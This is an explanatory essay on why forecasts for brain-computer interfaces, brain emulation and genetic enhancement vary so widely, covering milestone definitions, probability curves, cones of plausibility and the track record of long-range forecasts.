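# Why timelines for brain-computer interfaces, brain emulation and biological enhancement are so uncertain

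## The three paths and what a timeline estimate states

Brain-computer interfaces, whole brain emulation and biological enhancement are three proposed routes to intelligence beyond what any human has today. They are called alternative paths because none of them starts from machine learning, the method behind current AI systems. Forecasters' published dates for each span decades, partly because so much about brains and genes is unknown. Forecasters also use the same name for different events and report the same beliefs in different ways, which adds to the spread, but a careful reader can correct for these differences.

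### A present-day example of each path

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Sebastian Gomez-Peña, a British medical student, was paralysed when he broke his neck in a diving accident. A surgeon used a robot to insert threads ten times thinner than a human hair into his motor cortex, the area that controls hand and finger movement. A coin-shaped device in his skull sends the activity they record wirelessly to a computer. He can now move a cursor, open files and play chess without touching the machine, according to The News International's *Paralysed student controls computer with Neuralink brain chip*. Neuralink, which makes the implant, had 21 trial participants worldwide in January 2026, Reuters reported.

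Whole brain emulation means a computer model that behaves like a particular kind of brain because it reproduces that brain's internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

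In the best-known current example, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's whole brain in 2024, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They took the wiring from an existing connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. By activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, they could predict which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

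Biological enhancement covers any rise in human cognitive ability through genes, reproduction, drugs or other changes to the body. For example, a couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation may have several embryos, which a laboratory can rank. It takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA at many positions, and adds up the small statistical associations between the variants it finds and some trait. The sum is called a polygenic score, and the parents can pick the embryo that ranks highest. This procedure selects among gene combinations the parents could have produced anyway, without editing any genes, which limits how much one round can change the trait.

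### Where the grouping comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, discussed these routes together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on the book, lists his five paths to it as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The three alternative paths are those that remain after excluding AI itself and organisations, which change how minds work together but leave each mind as it was.

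Bostrom argued that having several paths makes humanity more likely to arrive by one of them. A participant in the same reading group, commenting on the following week's notes, *SRG 4*, replied that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. The objection has force, because if a single obstacle can block all three paths, or a single advance can open them, they are not three separate chances.

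He rated the paths differently. In The Conversation in 2014, he wrote that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies but no new deep theoretical breakthrough. Researchers would slice a preserved brain thinly, image the slices, use software to trace the connections, add models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a large computer. He expected a crude, distorted copy before a faithful one, but thought the research would probably lead to AI partly modeled on biology before even the crude copy worked.

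Bostrom was fairly optimistic about biological enhancement. He expected modest gains from nutrition and similar measures, but thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One such technology, iterated embryo selection, would fit many rounds of selection into a single human generation. Bostrom did not think this would let people keep up with machines, which he believed could ultimately far surpass any biological brain. He found the path attractive because a more competent humanity would handle the arrival of machine intelligence better, though he accepted that smarter people would also make it arrive sooner.

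Bostrom ranked interfaces last. A reader quotes his reasons in a comment on the forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. Implants can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, so a healthy volunteer would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom doubted that such a benefit exists, because a computer outside the body already provides most of what an implant could. The eyes carry nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex well adapted to interpreting them. Faster input would do little unless the rest of the brain sped up too, and a device that replaced the rest of the brain would be an AI. Another reader replied that the bottleneck is output, at a few bits per second, so implants should aim to read thoughts out. That is a fair point about bandwidth, but it doesn't address the limit Bostrom saw in the brain's own speed of thinking.

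### Three milestones that writers run together

A forecast needs a milestone, a precisely defined event to date. Writers on the alternative paths often switch between three milestones. *Demonstration* is the first time someone shows the technology working at all, in a patient, an animal or a laboratory. *Enhancement* is the first use that makes a healthy person, or a copy of a person, more capable than people are today. *Wide use* begins when enough people or copies have the new ability for it to matter to society.

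Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make a similar distinction for AI between a capability existing, its deployment, and the transformation of society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the choice of event changed the median date by 69 years, from 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task to 2116 for the full automation of labour.

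Brain-computer interfaces had already been demonstrated by 2014, when *SRG 4* linked to systems that let locked-in patients communicate and people control robot arms. Twelve years later, in November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable interface, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Companies submit the results of a pivotal trial when they seek permission to sell a product. This trial tests whether patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can operate digital devices. It does not aim to enhance healthy users. Even if such enhancement came in the mid-2030s, it would be two decades after the demonstrations, and wide use would come later still.

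The middle milestone has to specify which ability it means, as Neuralink's own figures show. A person without a disability transmits an average of 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several participants have reached that range and one exceeded it in his first week, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). On a very literal reading, that participant is already more capable than the average person today, though hardly anyone would call this greater intelligence.

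The gap for emulation is longer. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Nearly forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues described models that reproduce particular worm behaviours. But experimenters had recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and when the team rated simulations of various species on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them. A copy of a human being that outperforms human beings is much further off. Once such a copy existed, however, its use might spread quickly, because people can duplicate software. Sarma and colleagues give ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, as an example of rapid adoption. They contrast it with electricity in American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption.

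A clinic that ranks embryos in 2026 has demonstrated embryo selection as soon as the parents choose one. The child, born in 2027, would start a research career in the 2050s, and until roughly then nobody could observe the adult ability that selection was meant to raise. Wide use would require large numbers of such births, year after year, and then the same wait. Iterated selection would compress several generations of breeding into one, but the resulting child would still have to grow up.

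### What a timeline estimate contains

A timeline estimate gives the probability that a milestone will have happened by each date, and the probability that it never happens, called the never-share. On a graph, the estimate is a curve of cumulative probability. The curve can't fall over time, because an event that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. If *T* is the date of the milestone, the height of the curve at year *t* is F(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*). If the forecaster thinks the milestone may never happen, the curve levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the never-share.

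Suppose a forecaster gives the invented numbers in the middle column below, with a never-share of 20%.

| Date | Chance that it has happened | Same chance, if it happens at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 20% | 25% |
| 2045 | 25% | 31% |
| 2060 | 40% | 50% |
| 2070 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2085 | 60% | 75% |
| 2140 | 75% | 94% |
| Never | 20% | left out |

Her median is 2070, meaning she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened by then. Her interquartile range is 2045 to 2140. She gives the milestone a 25% chance of happening by 2045 and a 75% chance by 2140, so half of the probability falls between those dates and 25% falls after 2140.

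Suppose an interviewer asks her "When will it happen?" If she answers on the assumption that it will, she drops the never-share and divides every other figure by 0.8, which gives the right-hand column. Her median moves to 2060, the year in which the original curve stood at 40%. The interquartile range shrinks from 95 years to 45 (2040 to 2085). Her views have not changed, but a reader who saw the two answers in different places would think one came from an optimist and the other from a pessimist.

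The effect is larger when forecasters put more probability on "never". A forecaster who puts 30% on "never" can't name a date by which the technology has a 75% chance of arriving, so her interquartile range has no upper end. At 60% she has no median either, so anyone who quotes a median year for her must have left out the probability she put on "never".

"If it happens at all" is one example of a condition. A conditional forecast depends on a stated assumption, and for the alternative paths the assumption is often that no advanced AI comes first. Suppose the same forecaster sees an even chance of advanced AI before 2050. She gives the milestone a 70% chance by 2070 if that AI arrives, because it would speed up the research, and a 30% chance if it does not. These average to the 50% in the table. She could honestly publish any of the three numbers if she included its condition. Conditions are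 easy to overlook in ordinary prose, as in Bostrom's article in The Conversation, which called human-level machine intelligence very likely, "assuming that scientific and technological progress continues".

Many published dates come with too little information to draw a probability curve. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises Bostrom as finding the technologies for emulation attainable "by very roughly mid-century". This estimate covers scanning, image processing and hardware, but it includes no probability that they will arrive by then or that they will never arrive. A cone of plausibility, the widening fan of futures that planners draw from the present outwards, differs from both a single date and a probability curve.

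### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and uncertainty that it cannot

The width of such a curve reflects different kinds of ignorance, some of which more measurement can reduce. The studies that *SRG 4* listed in 2014 used genetic data to predict only 1 or 2% of the variation in intelligence or education, although another study estimated that common variants account for about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The obvious remedy was to test and genotype more people, and the physicist Stephen Hsu guessed, very roughly, that researchers would need a million samples to characterise the relationship between genes and intelligence. Researchers can also track the cost of mapping brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish,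 and each new project makes the trend clearer.

Price data cannot settle how much biological detail an emulation needs, though. The connections plus simple models of each neuron may be enough, or the emulation may also need glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the many signalling chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that it would have to model individual molecules, and that the project is therefore infeasible. Two forecasters can study the same price chart, and one can estimate 2060 while the other says "never". A third who finds both models equally credible cannot average a date with "never". She can only average their probabilities, which gives 25% by 2060, half of the first model's 50%, and at most 50% in the long run. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the level of detail a strictly empirical matter, so experiments on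 how small brains work may one day settle it.

Sometimes the question is unclear even though the facts are reasonably clear. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's fly model to a simulated body and claimed the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the new part, which joins the brain to the body. That September, after a new fly connectome had set off a wave of videos of virtual flies playing computer games, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

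The date of the first fly brain emulation depends on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and by that standard alone the date could be 2024. If the emulation also needs a body, the date might be 2026, provided Eon's claim holds up. If it must also include chemical signalling, which current models largely omit, no one has built one yet. Further observation of the fly will not settle which definition to use, so a forecaster has to specify one before giving a date.

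Clearer wording does not remove every dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. They recommend asking whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, because a consensus date does not show which.

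## The cone of plausibility and how it differs from a probability range

Planners who cannot get experts to agree on a date sometimes describe several futures instead. The cone of plausibility is a picture of those futures. Its tip is the present, and it widens with time because a situation can change in more ways over thirty years than over three. Its first users did not attach probabilities to its edges, though it looks like the error band around a statistical forecast and readers can easily mistake it for one. A wide cone does not mean anyone has measured a large uncertainty.

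### The army's cone and its wild cards

In November 1986 the US Army began planning where to station its forces up to 2020, and it asked the Army War College what the world might look like by then. Charles Taylor, a futurist at the college, developed four scenarios with the army's planners. In *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (1988), Taylor placed them in a drawing called the cone of plausibility and credited the idea to two officers, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney. The 1988 report contains the drawing, although Gall, Vallet and Yannou (2022), in *How to visualise futures studies concepts*, date the first published version to 1990.

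The cone stands on its tip, and time runs upward in five-year steps. Taylor cut it at 2005 and 2020 with flat slices he called planning focus planes. Each scenario is a line that starts at the tip and crosses both slices. A scenario belongs in the cone if planners can follow a chain of causes and effects from the present up to a slice and back down.

In one scenario the United States has turned isolationist, and in another it keeps the peace worldwide with a large army. In the third, rising nationalism has ended the American military presence overseas. In the fourth, a slightly milder rivalry with the Soviet Union continues. The active army of 2020 has 225,000 troops in one scenario and 850,000 in another. These figures are not the ends of a range, because Taylor wrote that the set had no upper or lower limits and that no scenario was the most likely. He also wrote that using the cone does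 not make a forecast more accurate.

Outside the cone Taylor drew wild cards, events that seem implausible today but would overturn the scenarios if they occurred. His examples were a major war, a natural disaster, a worldwide depression and the USSR becoming a democracy. After such an event, planners would need a new starting point and new drivers, the dominant trends that move a scenario forward. Taylor excluded wild cards because he thought catastrophes and anomalies would make a scenario useless for planning. He also assumed that no scientific breakthrough would give one nation the power to intimidate all others. That may suit a study of army bases, but a cone for brain emulation that excluded breakthroughs would omit much of what could change the date.

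Taylor (1990), in *Creating Strategic Visions*, added a second cone that opens into the past, because a planner can trace a trend back to its origin as well as forward. By then the War College was using the cone to teach officers. Each officer chose a trend, studied it for several weeks and projected its consequences 15 years ahead, and the rest of the class criticised the result. Taylor did not think anyone could mark these projections right or wrong, since nobody accurately predicts the world 15 to 20 years ahead except by chance. He suggested that it might be better to judge the logic behind them, but the officers chose the best final essays by consensus. Taylor (1993), in *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations*, advised updating the scenarios at least every five years.

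### Possible, plausible, probable and preferable

The cone that most people meet today has several layers. Norman Henchey had sorted futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable ones in 1978, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew these classes inside a cone in 1994, in an article on the future of health. Joseph Voros, an Australian foresight analyst, began using a version in 2000 and kept adding to it. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, defines the main layers as follows:

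- A *possible* future might happen, but only with knowledge that nobody has yet. His example is warp drive.
- A *plausible* future could happen, given how people currently understand physical laws and social processes.
- A *probable* future is likely to happen, usually because current trends lead to it.
- A *preferable* future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen.

Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. At the centre of the cone is the projected future, which continues present trends. Beyond the possible futures is a layer Voros calls preposterous, for ideas that people refuse to consider. Preferable futures can fall in any layer, since people may want things that nobody expects.

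An outcome is plausible if one can explain how it would come about, and probable if it has a good chance of happening. If someone buys one ticket in a lottery of ten million, it is plausible that she wins, because everyone knows how that would happen, but the chance is one in ten million. Conversely, something nobody has thought of will quite probably upset a thirty-year plan, although any particular surprise would seem far-fetched if described today.

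Some researchers think plausibility is partly a matter of probability. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, compared people asked to name outcomes that were "extreme, yet still probable" with people asked to name extreme but plausible ones. Derbyshire takes the results as support for an earlier proposal that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. If so, a forecaster who calls human brain emulation plausible is commenting on both its chances and the state of neuroscience, and a reader cannot separate the two.

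Gall and colleagues compared 14 published cones on eleven features. All of them showed time running in a straight line and a widening range of futures, but they differed on the other nine features. Most distinguished levels of probability, for example, and some showed paths that fork at decision points while others showed only the end states. A reader who sees a cone in a report on brain implants therefore cannot rely on the picture alone and has to find out what its author meant by the edge.

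### How analysts build a cone

Intelligence and police analysts use the cone to generate scenarios. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management APP* (2025), guidance for British police, lists it as one of four techniques for doing so. An invented example about brain-computer interfaces shows the usual procedure.

The analyst begins with a question and a date: how will healthy adults be using implanted interfaces in 2046? She then lists the drivers, the factors most likely to shape the answer. The College of Policing recommends finding them by structured brainstorming, in which six to eight people spend about an hour on the question. They first write down ideas alone, one per note. A facilitator then reads the notes aloud, allowing no criticism, before the group sorts them into themes and discards duplicates. Suppose four drivers remain.

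For each driver, the analyst writes one assumption about how it will develop if nothing unusual happens. These assumptions go in the middle column below. She also describes another way each driver could develop.

| Driver | Baseline assumption | Changed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical risk | Surgeons still open the skull, with fewer complications | Surgeons can insert an equally good device through a blood vessel |
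| Advantage over ordinary devices | Users can match a fast typist | Users can communicate several times faster than by speaking |
| Regulation | Regulators approve implants for patients only | One large country lets healthy volunteers have them |
| Funding | Medical sales support a few companies | Investors leave after a failed trial |

The baseline scenario follows from all four baseline assumptions. In this scenario, many thousands of paralysed people use implants for everyday computing in 2046. Healthy people do not use them, because surgery would give them little that a phone does not already provide.

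The analyst creates an alternative by changing one or more assumptions and working out what else would have to change. If one country allows healthy volunteers but the implants are no better, few people volunteer and the world looks much like the baseline. If the implants are also much faster and easier to insert, professionals in that country start buying them and people elsewhere travel there for the operation. If the only change is a loss of funding, the companies close, some patients are left with implants that nobody maintains, and research returns to the universities.

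The analyst considers wild cards last. For instance, an attacker might take control of thousands of implants at once, and governments might respond by banning them all. She records this separately from the other scenarios and asks whether any plan would still work if it happened.

The College of Policing also asks analysts using this method to identify indicators that would give early warning of each scenario, so that decision makers can prepare a response. In this example, one indicator might be a regulator allowing a trial in healthy people. Such indicators can be useful even if the analyst has no idea how likely each scenario is.

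The procedure does not produce a probability. Four drivers with two assumptions each can combine in 16 ways, and the analyst may write up only three or four of them. If healthy people use implants in one of those stories, it does not follow that the chance of this is one in three or one in four. To estimate that chance, she would have to judge how likely each of the 16 combinations is and add the probabilities of those that lead to enhancement. British intelligence analysts have a separate tool for statements about chance, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes it as a standard set of language for probabilistic judgements.

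### Testing the technique on a refugee crisis

In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) tested how well people use the method. They trained participants in it and asked them what might follow within six months if the Turkish government banned Syrian refugees from entering the country. That horizon is much shorter than any in brain research.

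The researchers assessed the scenarios on five criteria: completeness, relevance to the question, plausibility, coherence, and what they call order effects or transparency. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, which the researchers could characterise as a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were significantly more likely to be of high quality on coherence than on the other criteria. Quality did not differ between baseline, best-case and worst-case scenarios. The scenarios that participants wrote first were significantly more likely to be relevant and transparent than the later ones.

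People with some training can evidently write coherent scenarios, but coherence was more common here than completeness or plausibility. Because coherence also makes a story convincing, readers may trust a scenario whose parts fit together and overlook that it is incomplete or implausible. The drop in quality after the first scenario is also a problem, because the method's main purpose is to get people to take the alternatives seriously.

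In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, forty Turkish students answered the same question after training in brainstorming, without using the cone. Each wrote three to six scenarios, and over half of the scenarios were rated highly on similar criteria. This gives some reason to doubt that the cone increases the number of scenarios people write, though it cannot prove that the cone reduces it, because the studies were separate.

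Neither set of criteria includes accuracy, so a scenario could score highly on all five and never happen. The experiment can help analysts write better scenarios, but readers cannot use it to judge how likely those scenarios are. It is an even weaker guide to scenarios for 2060, because their causal chains are longer and the writers know less about each link.

### Probability intervals

Unlike a cone of plausibility, a probability interval has a stated chance of containing the outcome. The forecaster in the previous section has an interquartile range of 2045 to 2140, which is a 50% interval. A 90% interval would run from the date at which her curve reaches 5% to the date at which it reaches 95%, but her curve levels off at 80%, so that interval has no upper end.

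Readers can test a forecaster who publishes many such intervals. If she gives 90% intervals for a hundred events, about ninety of the outcomes should fall inside once all are known. If only sixty do, her intervals were too narrow. There is no similar test for a cone of plausibility, because the planners who draw it don't say how often events should fall outside it. When one does, they can call it a wild card and draw a new cone, though readers may still criticise them for missing it.

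An interval for the arrival of a milestone covers a stretch of the time axis, such as 2045 to 2140, while the width of a cone runs across that axis and shows how different the world might be at one date. A slice through the cone at 2060 might include a world with human emulations, a world with only mouse emulations and a world where the research has stopped. To turn the slice into a point on a timeline, one would need the total probability of all the worlds in which the milestone has happened by 2060. The cone does not give that probability, and it cannot be calculated from the cone's area.

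Project managers use a "cone of uncertainty" that narrows over time, because cost estimates become more accurate as a project nears completion. Gall and colleagues trace it to work on cost estimates in 1958 and warn against confusing it with the futures cone, which widens over time. Brain emulation research will become more predictable only if researchers find out what they need to know, but someone who confuses the two cones may expect this to happen just because time passes.

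### The hurricane cone and its record of past errors

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone that widens with time, much like Taylor's. Its forecasters mark where they expect the centre of a storm to be in 12 hours, 24 hours and so on, up to five days ahead. They draw a circle around each position and shade the area that the circles sweep out.

In the standard version, the Hurricane Center makes the circle for each lead time large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in its official forecasts from the previous five years. If it had 900 three-day forecasts, for example, staff would sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 600th as the radius of the three-day circle. The cone widens because forecasters have made larger errors at longer lead times. Anyone can check over the next few seasons whether about two-thirds of storm positions fall within their circles, as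 they should.

This works because hurricane forecasts are numerous, similar and quickly checked. They all predict a storm's position, which is defined the same way every time. During a storm, the Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, and the error in each one is known within five days.

Forecasts for the alternative paths have none of these advantages. To size a circle for 40-year forecasts in 2026, one would need a batch of forecasts from the early 1980s that dated the same milestone in the same way, and the milestone would have to have happened. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so we know that a forecast of 2020 was at least six years too early, but not by how much. Even if someone does emulate one, that single event will give only one error for each old forecast, not hundreds of independent errors.

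Forecasters can try to use the errors of other forecasts, such as past predictions about other technologies. Those predictions form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. But forecasters have to argue that brain emulation is similar to spaceflight or gene sequencing in a way that meteorologists don't have to argue that this year's hurricanes are similar to last year's. A cone based on errors from other technologies would be only as good as the comparison between those technologies and brain emulation.

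### Detail, failure and the choice of an edge

A cone consists of scenarios, and adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability. If each of the four assumptions in the baseline scenario for brain implants has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The scenario is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though each assumption is likely. Adding a fifth independent assumption with an 80% chance of being true lowers the scenario's probability to about 33%.

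Real drivers depend on one another. Safer surgery, for example, would probably make regulators more willing to approve implants, so the true figure could be higher than 41%. But however the drivers are related, adding a fifth event to a scenario can't make it more probable, because the first four events happen whenever all five do. People often judge the longer scenario more probable because the added detail supplies a cause or a motive, which makes the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. It is a particular danger with the cone, because a scenario is included for having a traceable chain of causes and effects, and each link in that chain is another thing that could fail.

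A cone also does not show the never-share, the probability that the technology never arrives. Suppose one forecaster thinks human brain emulation will come in 2075 and another thinks it is physically impossible. They could draw identical cones ending in 2070, because neither expects human emulations by then. A planner can partly fix this by including a scenario in which the research fails for good and explaining why it fails. But the cone still does not show whether the planner gives permanent failure a 5% or a 60% chance, and the previous section showed how much that number changes the median date.

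Someone has to decide where the cone ends, and Voros describes his categories as subjective judgements that people make in the present and revise over time. In his account, the Apollo 11 Moon landing passed through most of them, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. Experts can also place the same idea in different categories at the same time, even if they have read the same papers. Bostrom thought that whole brain emulation needed no deep theoretical breakthrough, which makes it a plausible future. Someone who thinks that biologists have yet to discover how the brain stores memories might call it merely possible. Richard Jones, who argued that an emulation would have to model individual molecules, might place it outside the cone altogether.

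The original cone shows the risk of reading its edge as the limit of what could realistically happen. In 1988, Taylor placed a democratic Soviet Union among the wild cards, and at least two of his four scenarios for 2020 still included a Soviet threat. He repeated the wild card in 1990, in a paper that mentions the fall of the Berlin Wall and the turn toward democracy in the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Taylor had made no forecast that could fail, and he had at least listed the possibility, but anyone who had treated the edge as a limit for the next thirty years would have been wrong within four.

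Defenders of the cone can answer that its purpose is to make people consider more than one future, and that most of these objections treat it as a measuring instrument. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, describes exploratory energy scenarios as plausible pathways that bring out the uncertainty around a decision, not as the most probable developments. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, likewise hold that the quality criteria for knowledge about the future can be defined by its purpose. Voros dropped his own category of the "predicted" future because it distracted people from other possibilities. He suggests starting a discussion with the projected future and working outward to the preposterous, so that participants gradually become open to stranger ideas.

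A cone of plausibility contains no probabilities, but it can still help with planning. For example, an organisation that regulates brain implants may benefit from thinking now about healthy people using them, even if it cannot say whether the chance of this happening by 2046 is 10% or 40%. It can decide which trials to monitor and which rules would need changing.

The reply is less accurate about how people actually use the cone. The participants trained by Dhami and colleagues mostly produced a baseline, a best case and a worst case, a set that does fairly little to widen attention and that Taylor had deliberately avoided. Some users also use the cone to show probabilities. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a guide from a Canadian provincial government, recommends it for showing how likely a group believes various scenarios to be. The group plots how far each scenario deviates from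 the future that seems probable, and the guide acknowledges that the result rests on the participants' subjective knowledge. Recording a group's beliefs is fine, but a distance on a drawing is a poor way to do it. If the members think a scenario has a 10% chance, they could write "10%" next to it, and someone could later check how often their 10% scenarios came true.

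## How forecast error grows with the time horizon

A group that assigns a 10% probability to a scenario for 2046 must wait twenty years to find out how good its judgement was. Researchers can get an answer sooner by scoring forecasts that other people made decades ago. Only a handful have tried, and the share of forecasts they judged correct at horizons beyond ten years ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

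### The trouble with judging old forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such track records for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He learned little, because many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable. A prediction of "brain emulation by mid-century" is similarly vague because it doesn't define what would count as brain emulation.

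Precise forecasts can be hard to judge too. Few forecasters stated how confident they were. Someone who gets half her predictions right was overconfident if she gave each a 90% chance, but not if she gave each 50%. Most exercises also lack a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. The organisers rarely planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

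Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgement came closest to avoiding these faults, but as of 2019 Tetlock had not published results for his 25-year forecasts.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Those results appeared in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The researchers counted people as experts on a subject if they had worked or written on it professionally.

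The researchers gave each answer a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An answer of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The table compares the experts with a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change occurred. The rule is hard to beat because it uses that share, which nobody could have known in advance.

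| Years ahead | Nuclear experts | Nuclear base rate | Border experts | Border base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On both subjects, the experts' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years. Some of that rise is unrelated to skill. Few countries change status in five years, so a forecaster can do well by giving nearly every change a probability close to zero, but doing well gets harder over 25 years. The base-rate columns allow for this. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was still half that of the simple rule. The border experts' error was a third below the rule's at five years, but only about an eighth below at 25 years.

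Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons, where non-experts scored 0.08 at 25 years, but not forecasts about borders, where both groups scored 0.15. Tetlock and colleagues think it plausible that this is because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. They also extended curves through their results and projected that border forecasts slightly more than 50 years ahead would be no better than answering 50% every time, though this is a long extrapolation from only three horizons.

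The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the nuclear result depends heavily on those three. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a paper on the same forecasts, gives the specialists a score of 0.97 out of 1 for distinguishing countries that would change from those that would not, even 25 years ahead. The paper attributes such high scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

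The study also found that forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years mostly raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, provided it has not happened already, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters stayed too close to their first answer, although a risk that falls over time would justify smaller increases. Someone who makes the same mistake about brain implants will raise her probabilities too slowly over time and give a median date that is too late.

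### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored the statements in their own field from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

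An earlier review by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, found a success rate of 38 to 39% for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. If someone predicted in 2000 that a device would appear in 2020, it had to appear between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, so a device that arrived in 2010 would pass their test but fail the earlier one. The 14% is therefore more relevant for someone who wants to know *when* a technology will arrive.

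The 76% is generous for other reasons. Kott and Perconti rewrote forecasts that a technology was possible if research went well as plain statements that it would exist, so a heavily hedged guess could earn full marks. They published in 2018, before the forecasts were due, and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. A qualified prototype was also enough to pass their test, so the score reflects whether technologies were demonstrated, not whether they were widely used.

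Kott and Perconti describe two other long-range records. In 1981 a panel judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur, and 30 years later 13 of the 18 judgements had proved correct. Coin flips would have got nine right on average. Richard Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, but less than about 50% of those in other fields. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and rising capabilities already formed a steady trend in 1967.

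### Predictions of AI as a historical case

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known collection of predicted dates for a technology that did not yet exist. It assembled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, most commonly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions contradicted one another considerably and resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

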